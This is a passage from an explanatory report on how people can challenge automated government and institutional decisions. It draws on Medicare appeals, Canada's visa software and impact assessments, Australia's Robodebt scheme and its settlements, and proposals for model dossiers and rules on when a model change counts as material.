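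1. The facility must tell her at least two days before her covered care ends. It gives her the notice on Monday morning, and coverage will end on Wednesday.
2. She has until noon on Tuesday to call an independent reviewer, a company under contract to Medicare.
3. By the close of business on the day it hears from the reviewer, the facility must send her a detailed explanation and give the reviewer her records. It has to prove that ending her care is right.
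4. The reviewer must decide within 72 hours of her request, so by noon on Friday at the latest.

The facility cannot bill her for the disputed days until the reviewer has decided, but if she loses, she may owe the full price of any care after Wednesday. KFF Health News' *Nursing Home Surprise* gives an average price of $415 a day at one patient's nursing home, so waiting two days could cost her about $830. Hospital patients have better protection. According to *Fast appeals*, a guide on Medicare's website, a hospital patient who appeals by the day of her discharge can stay until noon on the day after the decision and pay only her usual share of the cost, even if she loses.

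Livanta, one of the two review companies, handles thousands of these appeals a week, according to its guide *Discharge and Service Termination Appeals*. It can do so because the question is narrow and the evidence already exists. A doctor reads the medical record and any letters, without interviewing anyone, and decides whether the patient can safely move to less intensive care. An official could not work out in three days whether Ruth still lives in Belfast.

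The design's weakness is that it suspends only one decision at a time. A Medicare Advantage plan that loses an appeal can send the patient a new notice days later. Acentra's *Case Review Connections* (2025), a newsletter from the other review company, reports that 26% of appeals by members of these plans were repeats, compared with 10% in traditional Medicare. Lipschutz (2026), in *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans*, cites later figures from Acentra, whose reviewers disagreed with the plan in 77% of repeat appeals. One patient received 12 notices in a single stay. Across all appeals by members of these plans, reviewers sided with the patient 48% of the time, according to the American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026), so a plan that had already lost once was more likely than usual to be found wrong again.

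Lipschutz, who works for a patients' group, describes an 82-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis who had broken her leg. Her health plan first tried to end her nursing care after seven days. She appealed six times in about six weeks, spending an estimated 20 hours a week on the appeals, and then gave up and left. Her pressure wounds got worse and she needed an amputation. The case shows how tiring a three-day appeal process becomes when a patient has to win repeatedly to keep her care, but one case cannot show that the notices caused her wounds to worsen or led to the amputation.

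Lipschutz wants plans to wait at least 14 days after losing an appeal before they try again. In a proposed rule for 2024, Medicare asked for comments on a longer pause but did not adopt one. Since January 2025, a plan has had to explain what has changed in the patient's condition since her last successful appeal, though Lipschutz doubts that plans take this requirement seriously.

### Software that may only approve

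Suspending a decision until it is reviewed does not help most people who apply for something new. If a bank puts its refusal of a loan on hold, the applicant still has no loan. An institution can instead let software approve simple applications and leave every refusal to a person.

Canada's immigration department uses software to process visitor visa applications, but an officer makes the final decision before a visa is issued or refused. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the department's published risk assessment and an outside review of the software, a decision tree that sorts applications by complexity. The software finds some applicants with simple applications eligible, and an officer then checks whether they are admissible. For everyone else, officers also decide eligibility, and only officers may refuse a visa. Officers don't see the software's rules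 or analysis, which should protect them from automation bias, although they may guess that a file without an automatic finding of eligibility is not a simple one.

The design prevents automated refusals, but it could harm applicants through long waits instead. Das and colleagues argue that the benefits are uneven, because routine applications move faster while complicated ones still wait. To learn how this affects applicants, they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, about 5% of which were in groups specifically about visitor visas. One applicant had seen the official estimate of the wait rise from about 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth in November. The department's assessment had rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

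The Reddit posts show that waiting can harm applicants, but not that the software caused the harm. Das and colleagues have no data on waiting times from before and after the department introduced the system. People who post on Reddit are not typical applicants, and they could not tell how the software had sorted their files. A longer estimated wait could also mean that more people had applied.

In principle, the software should shorten the wait for everyone, because officers have less to do. Whether it does depends on how the department uses the time saved. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications a month, of which 4,000 are simple and take an officer 15 minutes each, while the other 6,000 take an hour. Officers need 7,000 hours in total, and software that fully handles the simple applications saves 1,000 of them. If the department keeps all its officers, they can spend those hours on the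 backlog. But suppose it notices that software now handles 40% of applications and cuts officers' hours by 40%, to 4,200. They then leave 1,800 complicated applications undecided every month, and after a year a new applicant with a complicated case waits about five months. (In Canada the saving is smaller, because officers still screen the simple cases.)

An applicant in that queue has no decision to appeal, so in one respect she is worse off than someone refused by software. The queue may also contain more people from some countries than from others. The department tests the software for gender bias, but according to Das and colleagues its assessment does not substantially address nationality or wealth. The department could settle much of this argument by publishing waiting times by nationality, both for applications the software found eligible and for the rest.

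Requiring a person to make each refusal does not ensure that it is made carefully. One Reddit user quoted a letter refusing a friend a transit visa on the grounds that his finances were insufficient for the trip. The friend had reported C$1,500 for a stop of about four hours.

### When a missed deadline decides the case

Someone waiting for an appeal to be decided would benefit from a default rule, under which she wins if the decider misses a deadline. Delay usually costs an institution little and can even save it money, but under this rule it would lose the case by missing the deadline.

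Ruling for the person who appealed is easiest to defend when the institution caused the delay, since it can avoid losing by answering. Dispute bodies for social media in the EU may rule for the user when a platform does not send them the disputed post. Under Medicare's more cautious rules, if a nursing facility does not send its records in time, the reviewer may decide on the available evidence or wait for more, according to the eCFR. Because the facility has to prove its case, missing records should help the patient, and the facility may have to pay for any extra days of care.

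Ruling for the appellant by default when the reviewer is late is harder to justify. A patient who loses her fast appeal can ask for a second review, but if that takes more than 72 hours, she gains only the right to go to a judge. That right was worth little in the years when Medicare's judges took more than 1,000 days. An automatic win would help her more, but it would also help people with no case. The benefits agency that received 30,000 appeals a month and could review 10,000 would have to grant the other 20,000 unread.

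That prospect might persuade the agency to hire reviewers or refuse fewer people. It might also lead reviewers to reject appeals in a few minutes each to meet the deadline, which would leave appellants worse off than a slow but honest review. An agency with such a rule would need someone to recheck a sample of the rejections.

### What delay costs

All these designs sometimes give people things they are not entitled to, which institutions often cannot recover. Powell thought the right to recover benefits would bring in little in practice, and warned that the cost of protecting ineligible claimants may "come out of the pockets of the deserving". The loss depends mostly on how long the review takes. Continuing to pay Child Benefit to an ineligible family with two children costs HMRC about £19 over three days and almost £4,700 over two years.

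Delaying the effect of a decision until it is reviewed also gives people with hopeless cases a reason to appeal. Powell expected most claimants to use every stage of appeal if their benefits continued throughout. If the appeal rate rose from 10% to 50%, the benefits agency would need 833 reviewers instead of 167. Without the extra reviewers, the queue would lengthen, and people who are bound to lose would gain more by appealing.

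It is unclear how strong this effect is in practice. Acentra reports that its fast appeals almost tripled between August 2019 and early 2025, while the number of people on Medicare grew by 10%. But the protection for patients who appeal was already in place in 2019, so it cannot explain the rise alone, and the repeated notices from Medicare Advantage plans must account for some of it. Making losers pay, as nursing patients may have to, discourages weak appeals, but it also discourages people who have a good case and could not afford $830 if they lost.

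On a social media platform, delaying a decision can harm other users. If a complaint put a removed post back online until someone reviewed the decision, a scammer could complain within seconds and carry on. TikTok rejected roughly 8 million complaints from EU users in the second half of 2025, and under such a rule most of the posts involved would have stayed online during the review. The majority in *Goldberg* accepted that officials may act first and hold the hearing later when the public is at risk, for example by seizing food that is unfit to eat.

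### Matching the design to the decision

Delaying a decision's effect until it is reviewed is most practical when the person already has something, would soon be harmed by losing it, and can keep it during the review at little expense and without danger to anyone. A basic benefit meets these conditions.

| Decision | Practicable design | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a basic benefit | Notice for everyone, then continued payment during an appeal | Overpayments grow if reviews are slow |
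| Ending nursing or hospital care | Continued coverage with a decision in days | New notices after each successful appeal |
| Granting a visa, loan or benefit | Software approves, people refuse, and a deadline applies | Long waits for complicated cases |
| Removing a suspected scam | Act first and review quickly | Honest sellers lose income meanwhile |
| Closing an account for a minor breach | Notice, with the account open during an appeal | Some users will go on breaking the rule |
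| Rejecting a job applicant | Software shortlists, and people read the other applications | Employers receive too many to read |

Some decisions call for a partial delay. A platform that suspects a shop of selling counterfeits could hold back the shop's payouts so that customers can get refunds, but leave its page online so that an honest owner keeps her followers. Uber could keep offering work to a driver with low ratings while it reviews his case, but doing the same for a driver whom a passenger has accused of assault would be reckless.

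Default rulings suit decisions where wrongly granting an appeal does little harm or is easy to reverse, such as whether to restore an ordinary post or pay a small benefit for another month. A visa office could not safely admit everyone whose file it had failed to open in time, but it could refund their fees and move their files to the front of the queue.

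## Correcting every similar case after one successful challenge

Someone who keeps her benefit during a review and then wins has lost no money, but her win doesn't help the next person affected by the same rule. The agency must follow the ruling in her case but usually has no duty to apply it to anyone else.

To turn one successful challenge into a group remedy, an institution has to take five steps. In Ruth's case they would look like this:

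1. Recognise the system error. The official who accepts Ruth's school letter has to notice why HMRC suspected her, and tell someone who can change the rule.
2. Find everyone affected. HMRC searches its records for other claimants who flew out and may have come home by road or ferry.
3. Stop the rule. HMRC no longer suspends people because a return flight is missing.
4. Reverse past decisions. HMRC restores and backdates the payments of everyone it has found, without waiting for them to appeal.
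5. Compensate. HMRC pays for harm that backdated money does not repair, such as overdraft charges.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government took years over the first step and less than a year over most of the fourth.

### An average treated as proof

Australians who work while receiving a benefit often have to report their earnings every fortnight, because the benefit falls as earnings rise. From 2015 the government compared these reports with the annual earnings that employers had given the tax office, and asked people to explain any difference online. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, describes what happened to those who did not reply or whose explanation failed to satisfy the department. It spread their earnings evenly over the period and treated the average as their income in every fortnight. (Two departments were involved,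 and Kyrou, the judge who then headed the appeals tribunal, calls both "the Department".)

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half. She truthfully reports no earnings in those 13 fortnights. Her employer has given the whole year as her period of employment, so the software divides her A$26,000 in earnings by 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she seems to have been overpaid by A$6,500. The department adds a 10% "recovery fee" and demands A$7,150.

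Staff had matched the same data for years, but an officer used to review the most suspicious cases and often contacted the employer. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, compares 20,000 debts a year under the old method with 20,000 a week under the new one. He puts the total at 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. (The weekly pace cannot have lasted, since it would have produced that total in 40 weeks.)

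The department's own lawyers had advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The pilot suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate, according to the royal commission findings excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department went ahead anyway, and collected the money by cutting people's benefits, taking their tax refunds and hiring debt collectors. Several people killed themselves while the department was pursuing them.

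### Hundreds of rulings that left the rule alone

People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. The first rulings to question averaging came in 2016. Terry Carney, the law professor cited above and then a tribunal member, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* dates his ruling to March 8, 2017. Carney had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to address particular questions of law, but it did not attend and left two of them unanswered.

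Kyrou counts 431 rulings between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it, so the department lost about four in five. It did not appeal against any of the 431. It reasoned that it could keep using averaging because some tribunal members accepted it.

Accepting its losses suited the department because the tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions, whereas it usually published decisions at the next level up. In May 2018 someone in the department advised against challenging one ruling because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department also failed to mention Carney's ruling to the tribunal in later cases, so each new appellant had to make the argument from the beginning.

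Losing these appeals also cost the agency little. The debts totalled A$1.751 billion, an average of about A$2,200 each, so cancelling 431 of them cost roughly A$950,000. Carney estimates that only about one wrong debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, so an agency that treats such rulings as a running cost can afford to lose nearly every appeal.

The manager of the department's appeals branch gave a different explanation. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she told the royal commission that her branch of 400 people could not possibly read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year, so time was probably not the main obstacle. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation did not make up for this failure, as officials concealed the 2014 legal advice from his office.

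### The test case

In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, challenged the debts in the Federal Court, whose rulings are public. The government cancelled the debt of Legal Aid's first client, Madeleine Masterton, which left the court with little to decide. It also cancelled the debt of the second client, Deanna Amato, but her case continued, and on November 27 the court declared, with the government's agreement, that her debt was unlawful. An institution can often end a dangerous challenge by giving the challenger what she asked for, so a test case needs a client who will continue after that.

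| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2014 | Department's lawyers advise that averaging is inconsistent with the law |
| 2015 | Pilot begins |
| 2016 | First tribunal rulings question averaging; the online system starts in September |
| March 8, 2017 | Carney rules that averaging cannot prove a debt |
| November 2019 | Government stops raising debts from averaging alone; court rules for Amato |
| June 2020 | Scheme ends |
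| November 2020 | Government settles a class action on the day set for trial |
| June 11, 2021 | Court approves the A$112 million settlement |
| July 7, 2023 | Royal commission reports |
| June 23, 2026 | Court approves a further A$475 million |

The Amato ruling came 994 days after Carney's ruling, and the scheme ended more than three years after Carney's. Counting from the first adverse rulings in 2016, the delay was between three and a half and four and a half years. If the department had raised its 794,000 debts at an even pace between September 2016 and November 2019, about 680,000 would have come after Carney's ruling. The actual pace was uneven, but most of the harm could probably have been avoided.

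Once the government accepted that the debts were invalid, it reversed them quickly, without requiring the people affected to appeal. *Rewinding Robodebt* (Browne and Brumby-Rendell, 2020) describes a programme to refund A$721 million to 373,000 people, most of whom were due to be repaid by November 2020. The government also set aside nearly 50,000 debts that nobody had begun to repay.

Finding particular cases was sometimes much harder, because the department had not labelled them. Carney reports that staff counting Robodebt appeals for the royal commission had to search files for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. They could not do this for the department's internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people asked for one and lost. An agency can avoid this search by recording which rule and data produced each decision.

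### Two settlements

In a class action, one or more people sue on behalf of a defined group, and the result binds members who took no part. The Robodebt class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, suited this procedure because the department had used the same calculation against everyone in the group.

Under the settlement described in the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the government paid A$112 million, including legal costs, as interest on the money it had taken. It also promised not to pursue the invalid debts and agreed to a court declaration that some of its decisions were invalid.

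The group's lawyers appealed against their own settlement in September 2024. According to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), the applicants had concluded from further evidence that the settlement was unfair, and wanted the court to set it aside so they could bring new claims. The government then agreed to pay A$475 million more in compensation, plus costs. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), which works out at an average of A$3,800 each.

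That is less than a quarter of the 526,000 people Carney counts, although some of the others may not have been eligible. The refunds reached far more people because the government already had their details and did not ask them to register. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says group members can choose a fixed payment, due by March 2027, or an individual assessment, with payments expected to start in mid-2028. For someone who received a false debt in 2016 and chooses an individual assessment, that would be a wait of about 12 years.

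### What Australia changed

The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) makes 57 recommendations, several of which concern the first step of a group remedy. It recommends that officials identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior staff, and that the tribunal publish such rulings.

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. Its president has to tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems in its caseload and can send an important case to a panel of senior members. Other members, except judges, must take the panel's decision into account in similar cases. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend a hearing. Kyrou thinks a tribunal with these powers would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017.

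Carney is less confident, since the tribunal can notice a pattern only in the cases that reach it, and an agency that receives a warning has three months to respond but no duty to fix the problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies and found that none had a public strategy for learning from tribunal cases. They were especially poor at using cases that had settled without a ruling. The Ombudsman wants agencies to report to senior staff every quarter on how often they settle and how often the tribunal overturns their decisions. Such reports would have exposed a loss rate of four in five even if nobody had read Carney's reasons.

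### Four days in England, years in the Netherlands

In 2020, A-level students in England got a group remedy four days after receiving their grades. The pandemic had closed the exam halls, so the exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades based on each school's past results. About 39% of the grades students received on August 13 were lower than their teachers had predicted. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust" and "dependable". After protests, the government dropped the algorithm on August 17 and let students have their teachers' grades wherever these were higher.

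Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly ordered families to repay childcare benefits. Its risk model counted foreign or dual nationality against them, as Pi and colleagues recount, and a family could lose a whole year's benefit over a small paperwork mistake. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the government has been compensating families since. It offered recognised victims a flat €30,000, but those who lost more must have their losses assessed individually.

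| | English grades | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the rule ran | 4 days | About 5 years | About 6 years |
| Replacement decision | Teachers' grades, already on file | Cancel the debt | Cancel the demand, then assess each family's losses |
| Main harm left after reversal | Some lost university places | Distress and hardship | Years of debt, including lost homes and jobs |

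Timing made a large difference. English students all got their grades on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Robodebt's letters went out over several years, and each one told its recipient that there were discrepancies in her own reports. She had little way of knowing that thousands of others had received the same letter.

The English government also had a better decision on file for every student, and using it cost little public money. Cancelling the Robodebt debts was just as simple but cost A$1.75 billion. Dutch officials could return the money they had taken, but no database records what a family lost by going without it for six years. To assess those losses, they had to hear families one by one, so they again faced the shortage of reviewers that a group remedy is supposed to avoid.

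Johnson defended the algorithm much as Australian ministers defended averaging, but he could abandon it easily. The quick correction therefore does not show that officials behaved better.

### Who challenges systems, and what they win

Pi and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 43 disputes over AI systems, including the English and Dutch ones. They found 87 candidates in a database of AI incidents, two earlier academic collections and the news, and kept disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable institution. They stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new patterns. The method favours disputes that attracted attention and leaves out the thousands of people who complain to an agency and hear nothing, so the figures below cannot show how often challenges succeed in general.

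People directly affected by a system took part in 26 of the 43 disputes. In all but two of these, they had help from a campaign group, a professional body or union, or a regulator. In one of the two exceptions, Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about fares. Individuals with allies may be more visible, but Amato also had support from Victoria Legal Aid.

An institution can stop using a rule without reversing the decisions it already made under that rule. Pi and colleagues record 16 disputes in which the institution abandoned the contested system, but they record compensation or restitution for individuals in only four of those. Some of the others had no obvious victims to compensate, such as the dispute in which Google withdrew from a military project after its staff objected.

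A successful challenge may not lead a state to correct similar cases. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care for nearly half of the disabled and older people it assessed. The state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted a wider audit until the courts ruled against it. Idaho refused to disclose its formula for care budgets, claiming it was a trade secret. The plaintiffs argued that people who could not see the formula had no fair chance to contest their cuts, and in 2017 they won an agreement to replace it. The state had still not fully replaced it in 2026. Pi and colleagues therefore advise challengers to plan for enforcement as a separate stage before they win.

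### Legal routes to a group remedy

A class action can bring money to people who never complained, but it needs a court, lawyers willing to wait for payment and a group whose members have enough in common. Associations can sometimes act without forming such a group. The GDPR lets a non-profit complain to a regulator on people's behalf, as a French human-rights group did for Uber's drivers. A 2020 EU directive lets approved consumer organisations ask courts to stop an unlawful practice and order redress. An association can also see patterns that no single member could. However, it may choose cases that suit its campaign, and people with an unpopular grievance may find no association to take it up.

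An agency or tribunal can also group appeals itself. In *The Agency Class Action* (2012), the American law professors Michael Sant'Ambrogio and Adam Zimmerman argued that agencies waste effort and give inconsistent answers when they hear thousands of similar claims one at a time, and proposed that agencies borrow methods from the courts. In *Inside the Agency Class Action* (2017), they studied three programmes that had done so, including Medicare's pilot of statistical sampling.

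One example of grouping similar claims is the US vaccine injury programme, which faced more than 5,000 claims that vaccines had caused autism. Its adjudicators heard the scientific evidence in six test cases so that each family did not have to find and pay for its own experts. The families lost all six, and the remaining claims then had little prospect of success. Grouping lets every claimant benefit from one well-prepared case, but losing that case also weakens everyone else's claim.

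Grouping appeals would have spared the Australian tribunal from deciding the same question about 545 times. But it would have settled only those appeals, and almost all the false debts belonged to people who had not appealed. Correcting those debts would have required the department to have a duty to reopen like cases, which obliges an agency to revisit its other decisions based on a rule once a ruling shows that the rule is wrong.

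German social security law comes close to requiring that every similar case be corrected. An authority must withdraw an unlawful refusal even after the deadline for appealing has passed, and pay up to four years of arrears. Britain has nearly the opposite rule for many benefits. When a court or senior tribunal finds in a test case that officials have misread the law, other claimants are generally paid under the correct reading only from the date of that ruling. This limits what the government has to pay for its past mistakes, but it also means the government saves more money the longer it delays a test case.

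A duty to reopen similar cases has to allow for the first ruling being wrong. In August 2024, in an Australian case about a different way of calculating earnings, a senior tribunal panel rejected the government's reading of the rules. This time the department publicly disagreed and appealed, and in July 2025 the Federal Court found that the department was right. If the department had recalculated everyone's debts after the first ruling, it would have had to do so again.

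The judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement said that much of the hardship could have been avoided if the government had either heeded the tribunal's decisions or appealed against them. A sensible standard would require an agency to do one or the other within a fixed time. If it appealed, it could stop applying the disputed rule to new people in the meantime, which would limit the harm if it lost.

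### Cases that only look alike

A rule can be wrong in general and still give the right answer for some people. If the student in the example had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported nothing, averaging would have calculated her overpayment correctly. When the government cancelled all the averaged debts, it presumably let some people keep money they had not been entitled to. This was still fair, because the department had to prove each debt and could not do so with an average.

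The boundary of the group can also be hard to draw. The Robodebt class action had about 648,000 members, according to Parliament of Australia (2025), but about 202,000 of them were ineligible because the department had based their debts on payslips, bank statements or other information they had supplied. These people had received the same kind of letter as the others and had answered it, so the distinction probably seemed perverse to them.

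An institution can reduce both problems by sorting cases before it corrects them. It could immediately reverse decisions that rest entirely on the faulty rule and have a person review those that also rest on other evidence. HMRC did something similar when it reinstated payments to people with payroll records and kept asking the others for proof. The immigration agency ICE did something simpler and restored every affected student's record.

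### Claims traded away, and the cost of correcting everything

A settlement that binds a whole group can give away claims that its members did not know they had. If the lawyers had not challenged the first Robodebt settlement, group members would have shared A$112 million without the A$475 million that followed. Only a royal commission with power to compel evidence revealed how much officials had known. Few groups can expect such an inquiry, so a judge who approves an early settlement often values the claims without seeing the most important documents.

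The government offered less generous terms over the other method of calculating earnings, income apportionment. Since at least 1991, when officials could not tell on which days someone had earned her wages, they had spread them across two or more benefit fortnights. These figures usually came from real payslips, unlike Robodebt's averages, but the method was also unlawful. The Office of Impact Analysis's *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that it may have affected 5.5 million debts, held by around 3 million people and worth A$4.4 billion.

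The government did not recalculate the debts. Parliament declared the old calculations valid and set up a scheme of small payments, open until January 2027. Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* lists payments of up to A$600, the amount for a debt of A$5,000 or more. Someone with five debts of A$300 can receive A$1,000, while someone with a single debt of A$15,000 receives A$600 and still owes the debt. Under the Bill as introduced, anyone who accepted a payment gave up every other claim over the method. The charity Anglicare Australia feared that people on low incomes would feel they had no choice but to accept.

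Cost is the best argument for this approach. The minister told Parliament that recalculating the debts would take billions of dollars away from other services. If the total were A$2 billion, recalculating each debt would cost about A$360. In a sample, officials had enough evidence to recalculate 410 affected debts. They reduced 264, typically by about A$99, and increased 119, typically by about A$67. For most people, recalculating would have cost several times as much as the error it corrected, so a flat payment without an investigation seems reasonable.

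The same figures do not justify declaring the method lawful after the fact. The government could have made the small payments automatically and still let people with large debts ask for a recalculation under the old law. The method's long history was also a weaker justification than the government claimed. In its official analysis, the government argued that apportionment was reasonable partly because it had gone "largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades", but most people who received Robodebt letters did not challenge them either.

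## Challenging the system before and during its use

Australian officials launched Robodebt despite legal advice and pilot results that should have stopped them, and the public learned of this evidence only years later. A law can make such evidence harder to ignore by requiring an institution to justify a system before launching it and again whenever the system changes. It can also require the institution to check decisions that nobody has appealed, and to stop using the system if it finds too many errors.

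### Canada's assessment before launch

An impact assessment describes an institution's planned system, the harm it could do and the safeguards against that harm. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to publish one before they use software to make or support decisions about members of the public.

The department fills in a questionnaire when it starts designing the system and again just before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points deducts 15% from its risk score. In one published assessment, the Government of Canada reduced a risk score from 54 to 46.

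The final score determines the department's duties. The table combines the current score ranges with the duties in the directive's 2023 text. The Government of Canada amended that text in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

| Level | Share of maximum risk score | Outside experts consulted | Who may make the final decision | Who approves the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Software | No special approval |
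| II | 26–50% | At least one | Software | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | A person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Suppose a department's system scores 92 out of 169, or 54%, which puts it at Level III. Earning 62 safeguard points lowers the score to 78, or 46%. That moves the system to Level II, where the software may refuse people without a human making the final decision. The department can earn 62 points without consulting anyone, because consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 available. It must also choose the lowest-scoring answer to any question it cannot answer, so the system looks safer when the department doesn't know about a risk.

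Departments assess their own systems and, under a peer review guide from the Government of Canada (2025), also commission the outside experts who review them. An official who has promised savings from a system has little reason to describe it as dangerous. For example, the immigration department gave its visa software the mildest possible rating for its effect on people's rights. Still, a written answer from a named official gives critics something to check that they would not otherwise have.

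### Asking the public first

The 2023 directive requires departments to publish their final assessment, but not to invite comments on a draft. American agencies usually have to invite comments before they adopt a general rule. If HMRC had asked people in Belfast which families its travel match would flag by mistake, someone would probably have mentioned those who fly out and drive home from Dublin.

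Open invitations to comment mostly attract people who follow official notices, and few benefit claimants do. They can also be very slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes a revision that changed one number in an American air pollution standard, which took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation. Comments written by AI are now adding to the number agencies receive. An agency would probably learn more by putting a few specific questions to advice centres and claimants' groups.

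### What Canada's assessments have changed

Departments were slow to publish assessments. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* reported in the directive's early years that only two tools had been through the process. The register of assessments had 18 entries in April 2024, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024) reports 22 entries by August, nearly half from the immigration department.

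The government uses far more systems than that. In November 2025 it published its first list of them (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries and found few completed assessments. It also cites an earlier count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a published assessment.

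That 4% makes compliance look worse than it was. The directive covers only systems that help decide something about a member of the public, so a translation program does not need an assessment. But 86% of the listed systems are for government staff, and such tools can still affect the public. Immigration officers use one called Chinook to process visa applications, and the register does not list it by name. Das, Tessono and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability".

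The assessments have helped people who challenge decisions. William Tao, an immigration lawyer, told Kaye about a document published with one assessment. It showed that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how software sorted work permit applicants. Lawyers had asked for such documents before, with little success.

There is much less evidence that assessments have changed the systems themselves. Kaye does not mention any system that a department abandoned or redesigned because of an assessment, and neither do Das, Tessono and colleagues. It may still happen, since a department that drops a bad idea at the design stage may never publish anything. But nobody outside the government can enforce the directive, because the penalties for ignoring it are internal.

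The government seems to have recognised that compliance was a problem. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official confirm in writing that each system meets the rules. It also proposed that departments record complaints and cases where staff overrule the software, and use these records to correct faults.

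In a more encouraging case, a municipality had outsiders map how information moved through its hiring process. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) reports that within three months the municipality had added formal checkpoints and new documentation routines. The evidence comes from interviews with people who took part, and it does not show whether hiring decisions improved.

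### A dossier that people can use in court

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the American law professor Nicholas Caputo wants assessments that courts can enforce. He is writing about US federal agencies, which reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". He proposes a file on each important system, a duty to act when the system changes, and a rule that judges should trust agencies that audit their systems well.

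To see how the proposal would work, return to the benefits agency that makes 1,000,000 decisions a month and refuses 100,000 people. Suppose it buys a model that recommends which applications for rent support to refuse. Before relying on it, the agency would have to compile what Caputo calls a Model and System Dossier, covering:

- what the model does, and how often staff depart from its recommendations
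- what data it learned from, and what is missing (here, the past cases include few seasonal workers)
- how often it is wrong, overall and for different groups
- how testers tried to make it fail, and what they found
- how the agency will notice if it gets worse, and what result will trigger a review
- what can be reconstructed about the reasons for a single decision
- every change to the model, with the reason
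- which officials are responsible for it
- what the vendor's contract prevents anyone from inspecting.

Much of the dossier resembles the Canadian questionnaire. The main difference is that the dossier would join the administrative record, the file an American court examines when someone challenges an agency's action. A refused applicant could then argue that the agency acted unlawfully because it never tested the model on people like her. An agency would need much less paperwork for minor software, such as a program that sorts the mail.

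Organisations already keep some of these records. In a survey reported in *Accountability Capture* (2025), eight respondents said they automatically recorded a system's upgrade history and eight said they recorded its performance, but only one mentioned its data sources. The paper also describes legal and technical obstacles to automatic record-keeping, so compiling a dossier would involve more than printing existing records.

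### When the model changes

A model can change substantially after an agency assesses it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* relays a warning that agencies may end up making rules "by model iteration rather than public comment". As a safeguard, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete a new assessment when it significantly modifies a system, but not when it applies a security patch. The department decides which modifications are significant.

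Caputo's "material-model-change trigger" would give the agency less discretion. The agency would set a threshold in advance, and any update that changed outcomes by more than that would be presumed material. An update could also be material if it changed the model's reasoning or basic structure, or affected some groups differently from others.

Suppose the benefits agency sets its figure at one percentage point, and the vendor retrains the model on new wage records in June. The agency then runs the old and new versions on the same applications.

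| | Applications a month | Refused by old version | Refused by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers | 50,000 | 6,000 (12%) | 10,000 (20%) |
| Everyone else | 950,000 | 94,000 (9.9%) | 94,000 (9.9%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100,000 (10%) | 104,000 (10.4%) |

The overall refusal rate rises by 0.4 points, well within the limit. But the new version refuses 4,000 more seasonal workers a month, and this effect on one group makes the update material. The agency would have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effects.

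Caputo argues that when an update in effect amends a rule, the agency should follow the ordinary procedure for amending rules. That may not help the seasonal workers much, because the federal statute doesn't require agencies to invite public comment on rules about benefits. An agency could also get around a one-point limit by making five changes of 0.9 points each. To prevent this, it should have to compare each new version with the last version it publicly assessed.

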